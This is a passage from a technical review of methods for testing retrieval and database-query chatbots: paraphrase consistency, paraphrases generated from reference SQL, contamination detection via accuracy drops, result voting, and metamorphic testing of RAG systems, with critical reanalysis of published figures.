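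| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9 | 23.1 | 50 | 37.4 | 7.0 |

The column for conflicting answers is calculated from the study's detailed results. The study's headline figures are lower (21.0 percent for GPT-4.1, and at most 47 percent for any model), but they can't be right for this set. GPT-4.1 answered 85.7 percent of questions correctly on at least one wording and 58.5 percent correctly on every wording, so its answers must conflict on at least 27.2 percent of questions. For the two maths sets, the study gives two incompatible versions of "correct on all", so those figures are best ignored.

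Faghih and colleagues treat "correct on any" as a sign of what a model knows and "correct on all" as a sign of what it knows reliably. Both measures depend on the number of wordings tested. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of answering each wording correctly would get all three of three wordings right 73 percent of the time, but all nine of nine only 39 percent of the time. Two chatbots are therefore comparable on these measures only if they were tested on the same number of wordings.

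Faulty paraphrases explain some of the inconsistency. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, as one would expect if some of the rewordings had lost a number or a condition. When GPT-5 also had to approve each rewording, agreement with the human annotators on GSM8K rose to about 97.7 percent. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7 to 1.4, while GPT-3.5's stayed near 12.7. The study's conclusion that its findings hold under the stricter check is true for the weaker models, but a third to a half of the measured inconsistency disappeared for the two GPT-4.1 models.

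None of the 13 models had a retriever, so the figures don't measure whether rewording a question changes the data a chatbot fetches. A model that answers inconsistently from memory may answer consistently when given the right passage. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones were generally more consistent, so current models are probably more consistent too. To apply the measures to fetched data, a grader can replace "right" with "the result set matches the reference" or "the passages contain the answer". "Correct on all" is then the share of questions for which every wording fetches the right data.

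### Rewording database questions from the reference query

Paraphrases for a database chatbot can also be generated from the reference query. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) gave a language model the reference query and the database's table structure, and asked for ten differently worded questions that the query answers. These questions tend to use the database's own names for things, so the chatbot should have less trouble finding the right tables, and any drop in execution accuracy should come from the phrasing.

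They did this for 1,000 questions from Spider's development set. Each model wrote its own paraphrases and then answered them:

| Model | Execution accuracy, original (%) | Execution accuracy, reworded (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5 | 69.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4 | 65.2 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 66.9 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 42.5 | 20.4 |

The smallest Llama model lost twice as much as the larger ones. But it also wrote the questions, so some of its extra loss may come from poor paraphrases. Giving all the models the same paraphrases would have separated the effect of the paraphrases from that of the model.

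The check on meaning was weak as well. Safarzadeh and colleagues measured how close the embeddings of each rewording and its original were, and treated scores above 0.6 as reliable. More than 98 percent of the rewordings met that threshold. One original question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries. Its paraphrase asks only how countries are distributed across continents, yet Safarzadeh and colleagues call the two equivalent. A chatbot that answers the paraphrase with names and counts has answered it correctly, but it will fail execution accuracy unless the comparison allows for the missing ID column.

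Lost details like this could also explain why accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B fell by 27.9 points on questions whose reference query sorts the rows, but by only 5.2 points on the rest. A rewording that no longer mentions the order, or mentions it vaguely, would have that effect.

Paraphrases written from the reference query also copy its mistakes. In the BIRD example, the question asks for the oldest person but the reference query returns the youngest, so the paraphrases would ask for the youngest. A chatbot that answered every question correctly would then be marked wrong on the original and right on every paraphrase.

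### A drop in accuracy as a sign of memorised questions

*SPENCE*, from the same research group, used paraphrases to look for contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training. A model that has memorised a question should do well on wordings close to the original and worse on distant ones.

GPT-5 wrote ten rewordings for each question. A program then drew the grammatical structure of each sentence as a tree and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original's tree into the rewording's. This count, the tree edit distance, ranked the ten from closest (1) to most distant (10). Six models answered the questions from four test sets of different ages:

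| Test set | Released | What happened to execution accuracy | Average Kendall's tau between rank and change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | Fell from rank 1, by more than 10 to 15 points at ranks 8 to 10 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | Held up to rank 3, then fell, in some cases by more than 10 to 15 points | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | Held up to about rank 5, then fell, by less than on Spider | −0.71 |
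| BIRD | May 2023 | Hardly changed | −0.35 |

The order fits the theory, since the oldest set shows the steepest fall. The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. Distant rewordings were not longer than close ones, and in a test with one model, accuracy still fell with rank among rewordings that shared a similar number of words with the original.

Still, four test sets are few, and they differ in more than age, as the researchers acknowledge. The size of the drop also depended on which model wrote the rewordings. When Llama 4 Maverick replaced GPT-5 as the writer on Spider, three models lost 6 to 8 points at rank 10, noticeably less than with GPT-5's rewordings. In a human check of 100 Spider examples, a little over 85 percent of the rewordings kept the original meaning. The share was similar at close and distant ranks, so faulty rewordings don't explain the slope, but they probably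 account for part of the loss at every rank.

BIRD scores may be stable partly because the rewordings make some questions easier. The BIRD question about Alameda County, for instance, refers to schools under the Elementary School District, which the database stores as code 52. GPT-5, which wrote the rewording with the reference query in view, changed this to schools "under DOC 52", giving the chatbot a value that it would otherwise have had to look up. Such help could offset the harm from unfamiliar phrasing, and would explain why most models did slightly better on the closest BIRD rewordings than on the originals.

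Memorisation can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on older sets either. Faghih and colleagues found many questions that models got wrong in the original wording but right in a paraphrase, the opposite of what memorising the original would produce. Contamination is unlikely when a company tests its own database, so a ten-point drop on Spider poorly predicts how much rewording will hurt its chatbot.

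### When rewording changes the ranking

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery*, tested Smart Search, a chatbot that finds maps, datasets and publications on I-GUIDE, a research platform for geographic data. They compared it with a simpler RAG system and four language models without retrieval. An LLM judge scored the correctness of each answer out of 100. On 170 original questions, Smart Search came first with 72 and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 56. On 100 reworded questions, Smart Search came fourth with 66, behind GPT-5.5 (77), Claude Opus 4.7 (74) and GPT-4o (68).

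The two sets don't cover the same ground, because 76 of the 170 originals are complex questions and all the rewordings are of simple ones. A fairer comparison uses only the 94 simple originals, with scores averaged from the published results:

| System | Simple questions, original wording | Simple questions, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Search | 83 | 66 |
| Simple RAG | 50 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 77 |
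| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 68 |

GPT-5.5 had no access to the platform, yet its score rose by 33 points on the reworded questions. On simple questions that ask for a specific fact, such as who produced a certain map and when, it rose from 26 to 71. New phrasing can't give a model facts it doesn't have. The rewordings were probably easier or more general questions that a model with broad knowledge could answer from memory, so the rise doesn't show sensitivity to wording. People had reviewed the 170 originals, but the paper mentions no such review of the rewordings.

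Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rewordings, and Kang and colleagues warn that this may have favoured Claude's own answers. That can't be the main cause of Claude's gain, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o gained just as much.

The fetched data changed less than the answers did. Smart Search placed about 79 percent of the right items in its top ten on the simple originals and 70 percent on the rewordings, while the correctness of its answers fell by 17 points.

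### What agreement says about correctness

Agreement doesn't prove that a result is right, since the branch chatbot could read every wording of the March question as one about February. But if a question has only one right result set and its wordings return different sets, at most one of those sets is right. If five wordings split three against two, at most three of them are right. Averaging the share of wordings in the largest matching group over all questions therefore gives the highest execution accuracy the chatbot could have. This calculation needs no reference queries, but it does need sound paraphrases and a comparison that ignores harmless differences such as extra columns.

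Agreement can still help pick the query most likely to be correct. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 4 31B, an open model, to write database queries and check them with tools. To answer a question, they sampled 16 queries for the same wording, ran them all, and discarded any that failed or returned nothing. They grouped the rest by result and used a query from the largest group.

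Voting among the 16 queries raised execution accuracy on BIRD from 74.32 to 74.77 percent, a gain of seven questions out of 1,534. At least one of the 16 queries was right for 81.9 percent of questions, so for about 7 percent of questions the vote picked a wrong query when a right one was available. Voting helped a much smaller model from the same family more, raising its accuracy from 68.45 to 70.73 percent.

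The method works when wrong queries return different results. Suppose 40 percent of a model's queries are right, and the rest scatter evenly over six wrong results. Out of 16 queries, the right result gets six or seven votes on average, and each wrong one gets one or two. If the other 60 percent all return the same wrong result, the vote usually picks that result, and more samples make this more likely. The right result wins 32 percent of the time with five samples and only 21 percent with 15. Kakkar and colleagues saw this in their larger model, whose wrong queries mostly agreed with one another. That model wrote an average of 3.4 distinct queries per 16 samples, against 6.3 for the smaller one.

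Because the procedure discards empty results, a chatbot that uses it can never correctly answer "none". All 16 queries also start from the same wording, so a misleading phrase can skew them all in the same way.

Voting across paraphrases rarely made Faghih and colleagues' models more accurate. The majority answer over all wordings was right more often than the answer to the original wording in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and question set. Those models answered without data. Voting over the result sets from reworded questions might work better, because a query can go wrong in more ways than a label can, so wrong results are less likely to agree.

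### Changing the data instead of the question

A chatbot that always looks up February passes every paraphrase test, but changing the data exposes the error. Lowering branch D's March sales from 51 to 49 in a copy of the database should remove D from the result when the question is asked again. The faulty chatbot returns A, B, C, E and F both times, so its query doesn't depend on the March figure. The reverse test is to change a February figure, which should leave the result the same.

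Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't need to know the right output, only how it should change when the input changes. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, applied it to RAG systems as follows:

1. Keep only questions that the generator gets wrong without documents and right with them.
2. Alter the documents before the system indexes them, or alter the retrieved passages just before the generator reads them.
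3. Have an LLM judge decide whether the evidence needed for the answer is still intact.
4. If it is, the new answer has to mean the same as the old one. If it isn't, the new answer has to reflect the change or the system has to decline to answer.

The tests used 11 kinds of change, including typing errors, off-topic sentences, different ways of cutting documents into passages, another embedding model, and an added statement that contradicts the right answer. With 300 questions from each of five collections, this came to 28,500 tests. On average, 4.9 to 10.2 percent failed, depending on the collection and where the change was made.

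Contradictory statements caused the most failures, between 11.5 and 27.6 percent. Some of these failures are debatable because the original fact is still in the documents. A chatbot that keeps its first answer without mentioning the conflict counts as failing, even though there may be good reason to distrust the new statement.

Kim and colleagues also compared their verdicts with the correct answers. Their test's F1 for detecting wrong answers was 0.927 to 1.000, while the best score from RAGAS, a widely used set of LLM-judged metrics, was 0.570. The set-up almost guarantees this gap. The first answer to every test question was correct, so after a harmless change, a different answer is nearly always wrong. RAGAS scores one answer at a time, without the earlier one for comparison. In live use, the first answer may itself be wrong, and a matching second answer would then show only that the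 chatbot had repeated its mistake.

Their tests check the answer, but a grader can apply the same idea to the retrieved data. If the company changes branch F's reopening date from 20 to 27 March, the retriever should return a passage with the new date. A program can check that without a judge because the tester knows which text changed.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, combine changes to the question with changes to the documents. They altered questions with typing errors, synonyms, new grammar and irrelevant additions. They altered the right passage by deleting the answer from it or by translating it into another language and back, and also tried the passages that several real retrievers returned. Each test scores 1 or 0. If the generator can answer without any documents, it has to stay right whatever it receives. If it can't, it has to answer correctly when the passage contains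 the answer, and say that the information is missing when it doesn't. The scores are averages:

- Query robustness varies the question and keeps the right passage.
- Document robustness keeps the original question and varies the passage.
- Real-world retrieval robustness keeps the original question and uses the top three passages from each of several embedding models.
- Overall robustness uses every combination. With five versions of the question and four of the passage, that makes 20 tests.

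On 48,322 questions about finance, economics and policy, document robustness was consistently the lowest, regardless of the generator's size. Questions that combine several facts scored worse than simple ones.

Query robustness is measured with the same passage for every wording of a question, as in one of the Con-RAG study's tests, so it can't show whether rewording the question changes what the retriever fetches.

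The two frameworks also differ on how a chatbot should handle a document that contradicts what it knows. Under *RARE*, a generator that knows the answer should keep to it even if the retrieved passage is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it should follow the changed document or point out the conflict. For a chatbot that reports a company's sales or opening dates, the second rule is better because the documents are the only authority and the model's memory may be out of date.
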